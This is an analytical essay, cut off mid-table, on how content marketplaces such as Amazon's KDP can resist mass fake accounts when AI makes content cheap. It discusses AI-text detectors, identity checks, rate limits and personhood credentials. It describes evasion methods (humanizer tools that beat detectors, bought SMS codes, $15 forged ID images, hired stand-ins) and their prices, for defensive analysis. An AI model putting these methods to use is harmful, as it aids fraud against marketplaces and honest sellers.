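# Defending content marketplaces against mass fake accounts when content costs almost nothing to make

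## Why free content makes the account the thing to defend

A content marketplace is an online shop that gets its stock from outside sellers. Authors upload books to Amazon, photographers upload pictures to stock-image libraries, developers submit apps, and musicians deliver songs to streaming services. Customers add reviews, which are also content. The company running the marketplace often publishes submissions after only a light check, and pays sellers a share of what each item earns.

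For a long time, the labour of making each item did much to limit how many one person could submit. Someone who needed six months to write a book could not submit forty in a week. Generative AI has removed most of that labour, and the effect is visible in publishing volume. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites an estimate that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025.

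A rise like that can have two different causes. One operator may control hundreds of accounts that the marketplace treats as separate people, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Or many real people may each be publishing more than they used to. The two look the same in an upload count, but a check that stops one person from running many accounts does nothing about the second cause. Both can lead to flooding, which means submitting far more items than buyers want, to profit from volume or crowd out others.

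The natural first response is content detection, which means deciding from an item itself whether it is machine-made, spam or fraudulent. It is still a poor way to decide what to allow onto a marketplace, although it has become much better than its reputation suggests.

### What a detector can decide

A text detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine text. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) compared four detectors on passages that included Amazon reviews and novels. It found that only the commercial product Pangram could wrongly flag as few as 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy. An open-source detector misclassified roughly 30% to 78% of human texts, according to a University of Chicago brief on the study, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated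 Detection* (2025).

The best tools have improved since. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of detectors on some 36,000 documents. Both Pangram and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones. Of 9,687 human texts, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but other groups also find very few false accusations. At least for plain text, good commercial detectors are now far more accurate than guessing.

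Detectors miss more AI-written text when the model imitates a particular author. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors and found that they caught nearly everything a model wrote from a short prompt. When the model first read five passages by one author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its text. The miss rate was 1% to 5% for fiction and 24% to 29% for scientific prose.

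The choice of model matters even more. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite human abstracts and sent a sample to Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human originals. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites from one model version and 79.8% from another, with the rest in between. Rewritten human text is harder to detect than text a model writes from scratch, so these figures probably overstate what a book marketplace would miss. But the marketplace can't control which model a flooder chooses.

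Writers can also evade detectors by deliberately disguising machine-written text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model polish 642 published abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished versions, depending on when the abstracts were published, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. When the researchers put their machine-written versions through a commercial rewriting tool, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. A writer who openly uses AI to tidy a draft is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who generates the whole text and disguises it.

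That near-total evasion does not hold for every tool or every month. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, audited eleven such tools and found that their output received average "human" scores from seven detectors ranging from 0.13 to 0.96. The lowest-scoring tool has the same name as the one that beat the detectors in Karr and colleagues' tests. But an operator needs only one tool that currently works. Pangram says on its website that it has internal models that catch disguised text almost perfectly, but that it does not release them because they flag more human writing as AI.

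Image detection is further behind. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, mostly in connection with public events. For 37% of them, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. The detector with the best overall balance caught 60% of the images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs. The collection is unusually hard because it includes small edits to real photographs, so detectors might do better at a stock library that receives wholly generated pictures. Even so, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) describes weak robustness to real-world image processing as a persistent limitation of existing detectors. For music, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) reached 99.8% accuracy at the streaming service Deezer in *AI-Generated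 Music Detection and its Challenges*, but warned about altered audio and music from models the detector wasn't trained on.

Suppose a marketplace receives a million new texts a month. Half contain machine-written text, roughly the share that Dibia cites for new books in 2025, and flooding operations supply 50,000 of those. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 500,000 texts, but 450,000 of them, or nine in ten, would come from sellers who are not flooding anything. Greater accuracy can't change that, because the detector identifies machine-written text, while the marketplace needs to identify flooding operations.

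At the error rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured, the detector would wrongly flag only about 100 of the 500,000 human texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a common setting in detector research, it would flag 5,000. It would miss 3,250 of the 50,000 flooding texts if the operators used the model that Pangram caught best, and 39,900 if they used the one it caught worst.

Some marketplaces may want to ban machine-made content, which would make all 500,000 flags correct, but detectors are weakest on the borderline cases. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the leading models tested by Desai and colleagues labelled the prose correctly only about 77% to 81% of the time. Many detectors also return a "mixed" verdict, which someone has to interpret. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate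 on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed rose tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted as AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) also counted "mixed" as AI, and found that two leading detectors disagreed on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles.

Buyers do not equate machine-made content with fraud either. Dibia read 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers. The book that drew the most accusations of AI authorship still held 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews. Two of the accusations were against books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so reviewers had come to use "AI-generated" to mean dull. Human-written work can also be fraudulent, as when someone sells a pirated novel.

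Suppose a detector stops 93.5% of an operator's items and each new attempt has the same chance of getting through. About one item in fifteen then gets listed. When each item took months to make, losing the other fourteen was ruinous. Now that items cost almost nothing to make, losing them hurts the operator only if the marketplace counts them against the account that submitted them and the operator cannot open another.

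### One operator, many names

The classic treatment of this problem is John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). It considers peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such systems give the same job to several machines as a safeguard, which is worthless if one machine can pose as all of them.

Douceur separates an entity, the machine or person, from an identity, the name it presents. Other participants see only identities. They can learn whether two identities belong to different entities in three ways: by asking a trusted agency, by running a test themselves, or by taking the word of identities they have already accepted. Without such an agency, only the last two are available, and Douceur proves four results about them.

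A test has to demand something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But it must also be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with a hundred times that participant's resources can present a hundred identities. If the tests do not all take place at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each one and present an unlimited number of identities.

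Vouching fails in a similar way. If a newcomer needs five accepted identities to vouch for it, an attacker who gets five identities accepted by any route can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with few resources can get several identities accepted if honest participants check newcomers at different times, because it can ask each group of five to vouch for a different name.

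The attack fails only if all participants have nearly identical resources, everyone validates all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of cheaters in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unjustifiable as assumptions and unachievable in practice in a large distributed system.

A marketplace is in a better position than a peer-to-peer network because the company that runs it is a central authority. The result therefore shows that a marketplace's defense depends almost entirely on how well the company can tie accounts to people, not that the defense must fail. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that trusted certification could in principle eliminate the attack, but that the authority must still ensure each entity gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing so.

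In practice, companies rely on someone else, such as a telephone operator, a bank or a passport office, to establish that each applicant is a different person. These outside checks can have the weaknesses that Douceur described. A code sent by text message tests only whether the applicant controls a phone number for a few minutes, so a business with racks of SIM cards can pass the test repeatedly and sell the results. Such businesses are part of the account market, which trades in phone verifications, ready-made accounts and borrowed identities. Customer ratings have the same weakness as vouching, since anyone with enough fake buyer accounts can give a seller a good reputation.

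### What a new name should cost

If a company cannot guarantee one account per person, it can try to make a new account worth less than an old one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) work out how much is lost by doing this. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up what any name has done before.

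When names are permanent, players can cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everybody else, so nobody has a reason to break the rules. This fails when names are free, because a cheat can take the extra gain and come back the next day under a new name, looking like an innocent newcomer.

The remedy is to treat newcomers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's "paying your dues" strategy, a newcomer must cooperate with an established player, who is sometimes allowed to cheat the newcomer. This happens just often enough that a player would lose more by starting again under a new name than they would gain by cheating. With a large population and rare mistakes, the average gain per round approaches 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave after each round. If a tenth leave each round, the average is about 0.95 instead of 1, so each player loses a little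 over half a unit in a typical stay of ten rounds.

The loss looks modest, but Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better once players make occasional mistakes or a few of them are malicious. When names are free, newcomers face distrust even if they are honest. On eBay in the 1990s, for example, a new buyer might have to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller sent the goods. A marketplace that gives new sellers small upload limits or slow payouts puts a similar burden on them.

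An entry fee does this more openly, but its flaw is that people value money differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a dollar is worth one unit to poor players and a hundredth of a unit to rich ones. Cheating once gains a player 1 unit, so the fee must be at least $100 to deter the rich. A poor player who stays for ten rounds gains at most 10 units, or $10, and so never joins.

They mention two other approaches. One is a bond, which the player forfeits if a central authority finds misconduct. They preferred plain fees because internet users in 2001 distrusted central authorities, but that objection is weaker in a marketplace that already has one. The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who each person is and issues them one pseudonym per community, using cryptography so that even the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym went to whom. Authors who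 use pen names have an obvious reason to want something like this, though it still requires an intermediary that can tell people apart.

### Four defences

Account-level defences are rules that act on the account and not on the item. Four of them recur across marketplaces, usually in combination.

Identity verification checks that an account belongs to a particular real person or company, by phone, document, face or company registry. These methods vary widely in strength, and even a strong one proves only that somebody real is behind the account. To stop one person from opening twenty accounts, the marketplace must also compare each applicant with those it has already accepted.

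"Know your customer" (KYC) checks are identity checks that financial firms, and some marketplaces, must make on those they pay. Payout-linked KYC requires the check just before the first payment and ties it to a bank account or tax number. Hobbyists can then upload freely and leave the paperwork until they have earnings to collect, and the marketplace can notice when forty accounts share the same bank account. The check does not affect operators whose income comes from outside the marketplace.

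A rate limit caps how many items one account may submit in a given time. An earned quota is a rate limit that rises or falls with the account's record of approvals or sales, and new accounts start with the lowest limit.

Under reputation staking, a seller loses money or accumulated standing if the account misbehaves. A cash deposit works from the first day, but standing takes time to build, so a seller with a thousand good ratings has a lot to lose and a week-old account has almost nothing. With either kind of stake, an honest seller also loses more if the account is closed by mistake (wrongful termination).

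### When flooding pays

A small model puts these defences on one scale. For each account that a flooder runs, let

- c be the cost of opening it,
- q the number of items it may submit each week,
- T the number of weeks it survives before the marketplace closes it,
- r the income from each item over the item's life,
- g the cost of making each item, and
- h whatever the operator forfeits when the account closes, such as a deposit or unpaid royalties.

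The account submits qT items in all and clears r − g on each. Flooding pays when

qT(r − g) > c + h.

A high g used to protect marketplaces. If a junk book brings in ten cents and costs fifty dollars to write, the left side is negative for every value of q and T, and a marketplace can give anyone an account. Once g falls below r, the left side becomes positive, and more volume means more profit. The marketplace then has to change the other quantities, most of which are properties of the account. Identity checks raise c, rate limits lower q, and stakes raise h. Payout-linked KYC raises the cost of an account that can collect money, and if the marketplace closes an account before the first payment, the withheld income counts towards h.

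Take some illustrative numbers: free content (g = 0), nothing to forfeit (h = 0), ten cents per item and ten weeks of survival. With a cap of 21 items a week, an account submits 210 items and earns $21. With a cap of 2 it submits 20 and earns $2. Compare two barriers to opening an account. One is a phone check at $0.26, the average US price of a text-message verification in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The other is some stronger requirement that costs $30 to get past. An operator who wants to take in about $1,000 faces these bills:

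| Weekly cap | Income per account | Accounts needed | Cost with phone check | Cost with $30 barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 items | $21 | 48 | $12.48 | $1,440 |
| 2 items | $2 | 500 | $130 | $15,000 |

With only the phone check in place, an operator facing a 90% lower cap needs 500 accounts instead of 48 but still makes a profit of $870. The same 10,000 or so items arrive, and spreading them over more accounts may make them harder to trace. For the cap alone to make flooding unprofitable, the marketplace would have to limit each account to about one item a month. The $30 barrier stops the operator at either cap.

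The $30 barrier works only while the ten-week assumption holds. At 21 items a week, an account earns back the $30 in a little over fourteen weeks, so a marketplace that is slow to close bad accounts loses the benefit of the barrier. At 2 items a week, earning it back takes nearly three years. An account recovers the cost of the phone check in less than a day at the higher cap and in nine days at the lower.

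Content detection also reduces what each account earns. If a detector blocks 93.5% of items and blocked items still count toward the quota, income per account drops from $21 to $1.37, which is still five times the price of the phone check. With the cap at 2, it drops to 13 cents, and flooding loses money. A detector that would fail on its own can therefore be worth using with a cap and even a cheap identity check, provided that operators do not find a model or rewriting tool whose output it misses.

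None of this applies to the other cause of rising volume, which is real people uploading machine-written work. If 5,000 people each upload two machine-written books a week, they produce as many items in one week as the operator above does in ten. An identity check will correctly pass all of them. Only the cap, or a change to what an item can earn, limits what they submit.

Honest sellers also bear the opening cost c, and a flat charge is the same for a small seller as for a flooder. To stop an account that would earn $21, the barrier has to exceed $21, which also deters every honest seller who expects to earn less than that. Rate limits therefore have a second use, because they allow a lower barrier. With the cap at 2 items a week, a barrier just above $2 is enough, and it deters far fewer small sellers. But the cap also slows honest sellers who have many items to upload. An established author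 moving a back catalogue of sixty titles to the marketplace would need thirty weeks.

With a $30 deposit on each account, the flooder loses $30 whenever the marketplace closes one. An honest seller with a 1% chance of wrongful termination loses 30 cents on average, but must have $30 to lock up, and the one honest seller in a hundred whose account the marketplace closes by mistake loses all of it.

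## What it costs to pass an identity check

In the model above, the cost of opening an account depends mostly on which identity check the marketplace uses. Published prices for getting past a check range from a few cents for a text-message code to several hundred dollars for an account that has already passed a document check. The table ranks the common checks roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
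|---|---|---|
| Email link | The applicant can read one mailbox | How many other mailboxes the applicant has |
| Text-message code | The applicant could receive a message at one number | Who owns the number, and who will hold it tomorrow |
| Photo of an identity document | The applicant has an image that looks like a valid document | Whether the document exists, and whether it is the applicant's |
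| Document with live face scan | The camera showed a face that matches the document | Whether the face was real, and who will run the account afterwards |
| Company registry | A company with that name and number exists | Whether the applicant acts for it, and what else its owner has registered |
| In-person or biometric enrolment | A living person took part and, if the issuer compares biometrics, had not enrolled before | Who will run the account afterwards |

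Company registry checks are hard to place in this order. An official entry may be harder to fake than a photo of a passport, but in many countries one person can register several companies, so the check does little to stop someone from opening a second account.

The weaker checks fail because the required evidence is cheap to obtain. The stronger ones only record who was there at one moment, so a real person can pass any of them and then hand the account to somebody else.

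### The price of a phone code

Researchers have measured the price of passing a phone check better than that of any other identity check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) presents the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a text-message verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The buyer gets a code sent to someone else's phone number, which is enough to register an account.

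The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index team found seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. The index uses four of these at any one time. According to its *Methodology*, a vendor qualified if it published its prices and stock and its verifications were similar in quality to its rivals'. The averages give more weight to prices with more stock, so they reflect what vendors offer, which may differ from what people buy.

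The University of Cambridge published these averages for the year to late July 2025:

| Country (all platforms) | Average price | Platform (all countries) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
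| | | Shopify | $0.08 |

Amazon was also among the platforms for which vendors held the most stock. The 12-cent price covers only phone verification, and people who want to sell on Amazon face further checks.

The researchers attribute the differences between countries mainly to the cost of SIM cards. Many platforms block the cheap virtual numbers that businesses rent, so reliable verification requires a physical SIM card and a device to hold it. In Japan and Australia, SIM cards cost more and buyers face stricter rules, such as having to show photo ID.

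Differences between platforms are harder to interpret. The Jerusalem Post found that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told the newspaper that messaging apps may be more expensive because they vet new accounts more strictly, and described X as "quite lax". But Anton Dek, another of the researchers, points out that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost from sales for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, and whatever they charge for the rest is profit. The price for a small marketplace could therefore be low simply because vendors have already covered the cost of the SIM card.

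Demand also affects the price. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. No such link was found for Facebook or Instagram. Users of the messaging apps can see which country a number comes from, so an influence campaign needs local numbers, whereas a Facebook account registered in one country works just as well in another.

The high price of a Japanese phone number protects a marketplace only if it requires Japanese numbers. Most content marketplaces, like Facebook, accept numbers from many countries, so an attacker can buy numbers from the cheapest country they accept.

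National rules have a limited effect on the sale of phone verifications. The researchers argue that regulating SIM cards would discourage manipulation, and in April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of cards that supply these verifications. The communications regulator Ofcom has timed new messaging rules to take effect alongside that ban. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications that used Russian numbers. But vendors operating from Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

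### From the price of a code to the cost of an account

The price of a code can understate the cost of a verified account, because codes don't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another worked more than 90% of the time. If the buyer pays for failed codes, a 26-cent code costs $1.24 per verified account at a 21% success rate and 29 cents at 90%.

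The account must then avoid removal. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence buys fake engagement to see how platforms respond. It found in its 2024 test that most platforms struggled to remove fake accounts. X removed half of those the testers had identified, which the centre regarded as good progress.

Verifying an account can also cost less than the price of a phone number, since one number may verify several accounts on the same platform. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculated the difference this makes, using 2013 and 2014 prices for Google accounts. A single-use code cost 14 cents, a SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents, and everything else an account needed cost about half a cent. They assumed that one card could verify five accounts, because an earlier study found that 58% of abusive accounts were linked to phone numbers with at least five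 accounts.

With a 42-cent card, each account then costs about 9 cents, compared with 14.6 cents for an account with its own code. With a 14-cent card, it costs just over 3 cents. Assuming one number per account would therefore overestimate the operator's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Ready-made Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents at the time, less than the cost of verifying each with its own code, which fits with sellers sharing numbers. When Maleki and colleagues substituted the Cambridge index's recent code prices, the factor was between 3.0 and 4.3 for the US and between 1.2 and 3.1 for the UK. Their other inputs are still a decade old, so these results illustrate the effect rather than current costs.

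In the model with 42-cent SIM cards, making the single-use code a cent more expensive raises the cost for somebody who needs one account but not for the operator, who buys SIM cards instead. Limiting each number to three accounts eliminates the operator's saving and adds no cost for a person with one account. If cards are cheaper, the limit has to be one account per number, which is a nuisance for a household that shares a phone.

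Even with these corrections, the phone check is not a sufficient defence on its own. Passing it costs between 3 cents and $1.24, which is still less than the $2 that the flooder's account earned under the stricter cap.

### Forged documents

Asking for a photo of an identity document raises the price of a fake account, though by less than one might expect. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of forged identity documents, describes an underground website that sold realistic images of passports and driving licences for roughly $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them. According to The Washington Times (2026), US prosecutors said customers mainly wanted the images for "know your customer" checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and could order up to 1,000 at a time for a discount. *The Confessions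 of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) reports that North Koreans also approached the operator. Law360 reported that a Manhattan judge considered the year he had already spent in jail sufficient punishment.

AI's role in this is disputed. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) used several publicly available image models to generate document images, then examined them as a forensic specialist would. The images looked plausible but did not reproduce the textures of real printing methods and security features. Vinogradov also suspects that underground sites rely mostly on templates and ordinary image editing, and use AI for extras such as the portrait. The study is small and qualitative, with examples chosen to illustrate its point.

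Both accounts can be true, because a marketplace rarely has a forensic specialist look at each application. It receives an image online and usually leaves the first decision to software. That decision depends on how well the software can tell real documents from fakes.

Das and colleagues tested nine detectors on images of 140 synthetic identity cards, captured with four devices. When they set each detector to let through only 1% of the fakes, all nine rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents, so a marketplace using any of them at that setting would turn away most honest applicants. Even when the researchers allowed 10% of the fakes through, several detectors rejected over 90% of the genuine documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini accepted every genuine document at its normal setting, but rejected 93.5% of them when set to let through only 1% of the fakes.

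This was a hard test because the detectors had no training on these cards. Commercial systems trained on large private collections may do better, and the general-purpose models in the test now have stronger successors. Still, the test shows how difficult it is to reject fakes without also rejecting honest sellers. If each $15 fake had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, an accepted account would cost $150 on average, and very little flooding would be worth that. A marketplace could have that protection today, but it would have to reject most of its honest sellers.

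Forgeries are also much better in some languages than in others. In 200 attempts to have image models fill in the text fields of a card, Das and colleagues found correct lettering in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. That helps an Indian or Chinese service that sees mostly local documents, but a global marketplace accepts documents from many countries, so a forger can choose the one that is easiest to fake.

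Some checks verify signed data instead of judging the picture. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has signed cryptographically, and India's Aadhaar identity cards carry a signed QR code, so software can tell whether anyone has altered the details. Das and colleagues consider such signals much harder to forge, but note that chips need special readers and don't suit many remote checks. A marketplace can also ask the issuer, but Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that the service which checks US driving licences against official records did not offer a comparison with the photo on file.

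A live face scan is supposed to close that gap by tying the document to the person holding it. Adler and colleagues already doubted in 2024 that face scans would keep working. Official guidance at the time was for staff to have applicants move their heads or answer questions on video, and AI-generated faces were becoming able to do both. Adler and colleagues urged standards bodies to test face checks against such fakes directly, because the usual error rates for face matching exclude spoofing.

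### Verified accounts and borrowed people

An operator can also buy a real person's identity. AMLTRIX, an open-source anti-money-laundering project, surveyed 25 underground markets and found complete identity packages starting at $30. Rolfe, in *The dark web’s discount identity market for bank biometrics*, says the packages contain a high-resolution document scan, a matching selfie and personal data. Verified accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges sold for $200 to $400, according to SC Media.

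The materials therefore cost about a tenth as much as the finished account. Some of the difference presumably covers labour and failed attempts, in which case the checks do impose a real cost. But sellers can also charge more for a verified exchange account because it is valuable to money launderers. A junk-book publisher would not pay $300 for an account that earns $21.

Which explanation is right affects how quickly a marketplace must close bad accounts. At $2.10 a week under the looser cap, the flooder's account would need about 95 weeks to earn back $200, compared with about 14 for $30. If passing the check really costs $200, the flooder loses money on any account the marketplace closes within a year.

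The price of a verified account also varies widely between companies that nominally perform the same kind of check. Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web* quotes an older price list on which an account cost $20 at one exchange and $1,170 at another. These are asking prices, and some sellers may well be scamming their customers.

Underground markets may not be where most accounts are sold. The security firm CertiK checked 300 dark web markets in 2024 and found that only 4% advertised verified cryptocurrency accounts or similar services. Sellers also used chat apps such as Telegram and Discord. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found fewer than 100 listings for social media accounts on underground markets and over 38,000 on open websites. One estimate that Adler and colleagues cite puts the underground trade in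 account registrations at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, a range too wide to be a reliable measure of the trade.

DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a trade in verified accounts and in "aged" ones, which already have a history. A flooder who buys an aged account may skip the low limits that new sellers start with.

Hiring a real person to pass the check is the hardest case, because the documents are genuine and the face on camera matches them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a website where people and AI agents post paid tasks for human workers. Four postings were for someone to act under another person's professional identity. One offered a native English speaker $60 an hour, for an estimated 30 hours, to attend job interviews and daily team meetings under an existing profile. A related posting from the same source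 drew 72 applications.

Those jobs involved weeks of pretending. Verifying a seller account takes a few minutes, so paying someone to do it should cost far less than $1,800, particularly where wages are low. Better cameras and forgery detectors don't change this price, so a marketplace has to look for signs that appear after the check, such as shared bank accounts.

### What honest sellers pay

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, so a required document check shuts them out. Refugees may have lost their papers. Other people have papers with outdated details, and Adler and colleagues note that a person must contact many US agencies to change a name.

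People with valid documents also get rejected. Das and colleagues warn that detectors trained on a narrow range of documents can make systematic errors on less familiar scripts and issuing countries. The marketplace may not notice, because applicants who fail the check never become sellers and so don't appear in its figures. Human review and appeals would help, but each case costs money.

Collecting identity documents also exposes everyone who passes the check to the risk of a leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor may have exposed images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to settle disputes about their age. A leaked passport takes much longer to replace than a leaked password, and users can't replace the face in the photo.

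Such leaks weaken the checks themselves. The $30 packages contain a document scan and a matching selfie, so a marketplace that stores its sellers' documents carelessly can make it cheaper to pass the identity checks of every other company that asks for the same evidence. Deleting the images after the check reduces this risk but makes it harder to recognise the same document when it turns up again.

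Finally, authors who pass an identity check give up some anonymity. A marketplace can let them publish under pen names while keeping their legal names on file, which is enough for most authors. But someone writing about an abusive former partner or a repressive government has to trust that the file will never leak and that no court will order the marketplace to hand it over. Adler and colleagues argue that document checks often collect more than they need. A marketplace that wants one account per person has to know that its applicants are different people, but it doesn't have to know who they are.

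### Proving "one person" without a name

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which are digital certificates that let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one. The credentials resemble the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier that Friedman and Resnick described in 2001, and the cryptography behind them goes back to the 1980s.

To get a credential, a person shows an issuer evidence that depends on the physical world, such as a passport, a tax number or their presence in an office. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential, then issues one, which the person keeps on a phone or other device.

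When the person later opens an account, the marketplace asks for proof of a credential. The person's device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. This one shows that the person holds a valid credential from an accepted issuer and has not yet used it at this marketplace. The marketplace receives a pseudonym that works only there. It can't match this to the person's pseudonym on another site, even if the two sites and the issuer pool their records. The issuer does not learn that anyone used the credential.

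The marketplace can then limit each credential to one account, or three, and refuse a new account to anyone it has banned. If the limit is one, an operator who wants 48 accounts must obtain 48 people's credentials. This provides most of what Douceur found missing in systems without a trusted agency, and it requires no central list of who owns which account.

One design choice is how many issuers to accept. A single issuer for everyone can strictly enforce a limit of one credential per person, but it can also shut people out of much of the internet. With unlimited issuers, the limit disappears. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers that each give a person one credential. If a marketplace accepts five issuers, one person can hold up to five accounts, which is still far fewer than 500.

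Having several issuers reduces their power but doesn't remove it. An issuer could secretly create credentials for people who do not exist, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open-source software and storing as little data as possible, but someone would have to enforce these measures. They also disclose that several contributors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, one of the best-known systems of this kind. They say the paper does not endorse World ID.

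People can still rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them on, if one credential can open unlimited accounts at a service. If each service limits the accounts per credential, a renter gets fewer accounts from each person, and credentials that expire quickly force the renter to go back to the owner. Both measures raise the price of a borrowed identity. However, the privacy protections also hide some evidence of renting. If 48 people sell their credentials to the same broker, the marketplace sees 48 unrelated pseudonyms and must rely on other clues, such as payment details or behaviour.

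Because of tax rules, paid sellers' payment details usually include a legal name, so a personhood credential gives these sellers less privacy than it seems to. It would make more difference for reviewers and for hobbyists who upload work for free, since a marketplace currently has little reason to know their names and few good ways to limit how many accounts they open.

Personhood credentials would also make a ban much more serious. Today an honest seller whose account the marketplace closes by mistake can often start again under another email address, even if the rules forbid it. Personhood credentials would prevent this, just as they would prevent a flooder from returning. Adler and colleagues accept that people who break a rule by accident could suffer, and want services to make their rules easy to find. A similar conflict arises when someone loses a phone and needs a new credential. If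 replacement is easy, some people will use the process to collect several credentials, but if it is hard, honest users will be locked out.

Credentials that depend on government documents would exclude the same 850 million people as document checks. Biometric systems can enrol people without papers, but their operators have to persuade those people, and regulators, that scanning bodies is acceptable. Several governments restricted data collection by Worldcoin, as World ID's parent project was then called, though some later lifted their restrictions.

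Worldcoin, since renamed World, reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and began enrolling people in six US cities in May 2025. Another system, Proof of Humanity, had about 17,000 members in 2022, and the Canadian province of British Columbia was already issuing a similar credential. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Whether a national wallet can serve as a personhood credential depends on its design, especially on whether websites can link a person's visits to one another.

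A marketplace with sellers in every country would lose many of them if it made any of these compulsory now. Adler and colleagues suggest that exclusion will be less of a problem if services keep credentials optional and use them to unlock extra features. For a marketplace, the obvious extra is a higher upload limit, with a low limit for accounts that don't present a credential.

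## Amazon's self-publishing service: caps on new titles

Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) lets anyone sell a book on Amazon without a publisher. The author uploads a file, and Amazon sells it as an ebook, prints paperback and hardcover copies when customers order them, and pays the author a royalty on each sale. Many of the ebooks are also in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow as many books as they like for $12 a month.

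Amazon protects the service with a limit on new titles, an identity check, a rule of one account per person and a delay before it pays royalties. It has cut the limit repeatedly since generative AI arrived, and the number of new ebooks tripled over the same period.

### From three titles a day to two a week

Amazon set a limit of three new titles a day in September 2023. Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles* quotes the company as "lowering" the limit, so one already existed. Amazon did not give the new number at first but later confirmed it to the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation. The company said it had not seen a spike in publishing and wanted to guard against abuse. It expected the change to affect very few publishers, who could ask for an exception.

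In the same month, Amazon began requiring authors to tell it when a book contained AI-generated text, images or translations. Amazon does not share this information with readers. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares archived copies of the rule with the current page and finds the same wording throughout. Amazon has tightened the cap instead.

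According to Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, Amazon introduced a limit of ten titles a week in 2025 and cut it to two per format a week from 21 September 2026. An author can therefore publish two books a week, each as an ebook, a paperback and a hardcover. The limit applies only to new titles and resets every Sunday.

| In force from | Cap on one account | Yearly maximum | Time to upload 60 older books |
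|---|---|---|---|
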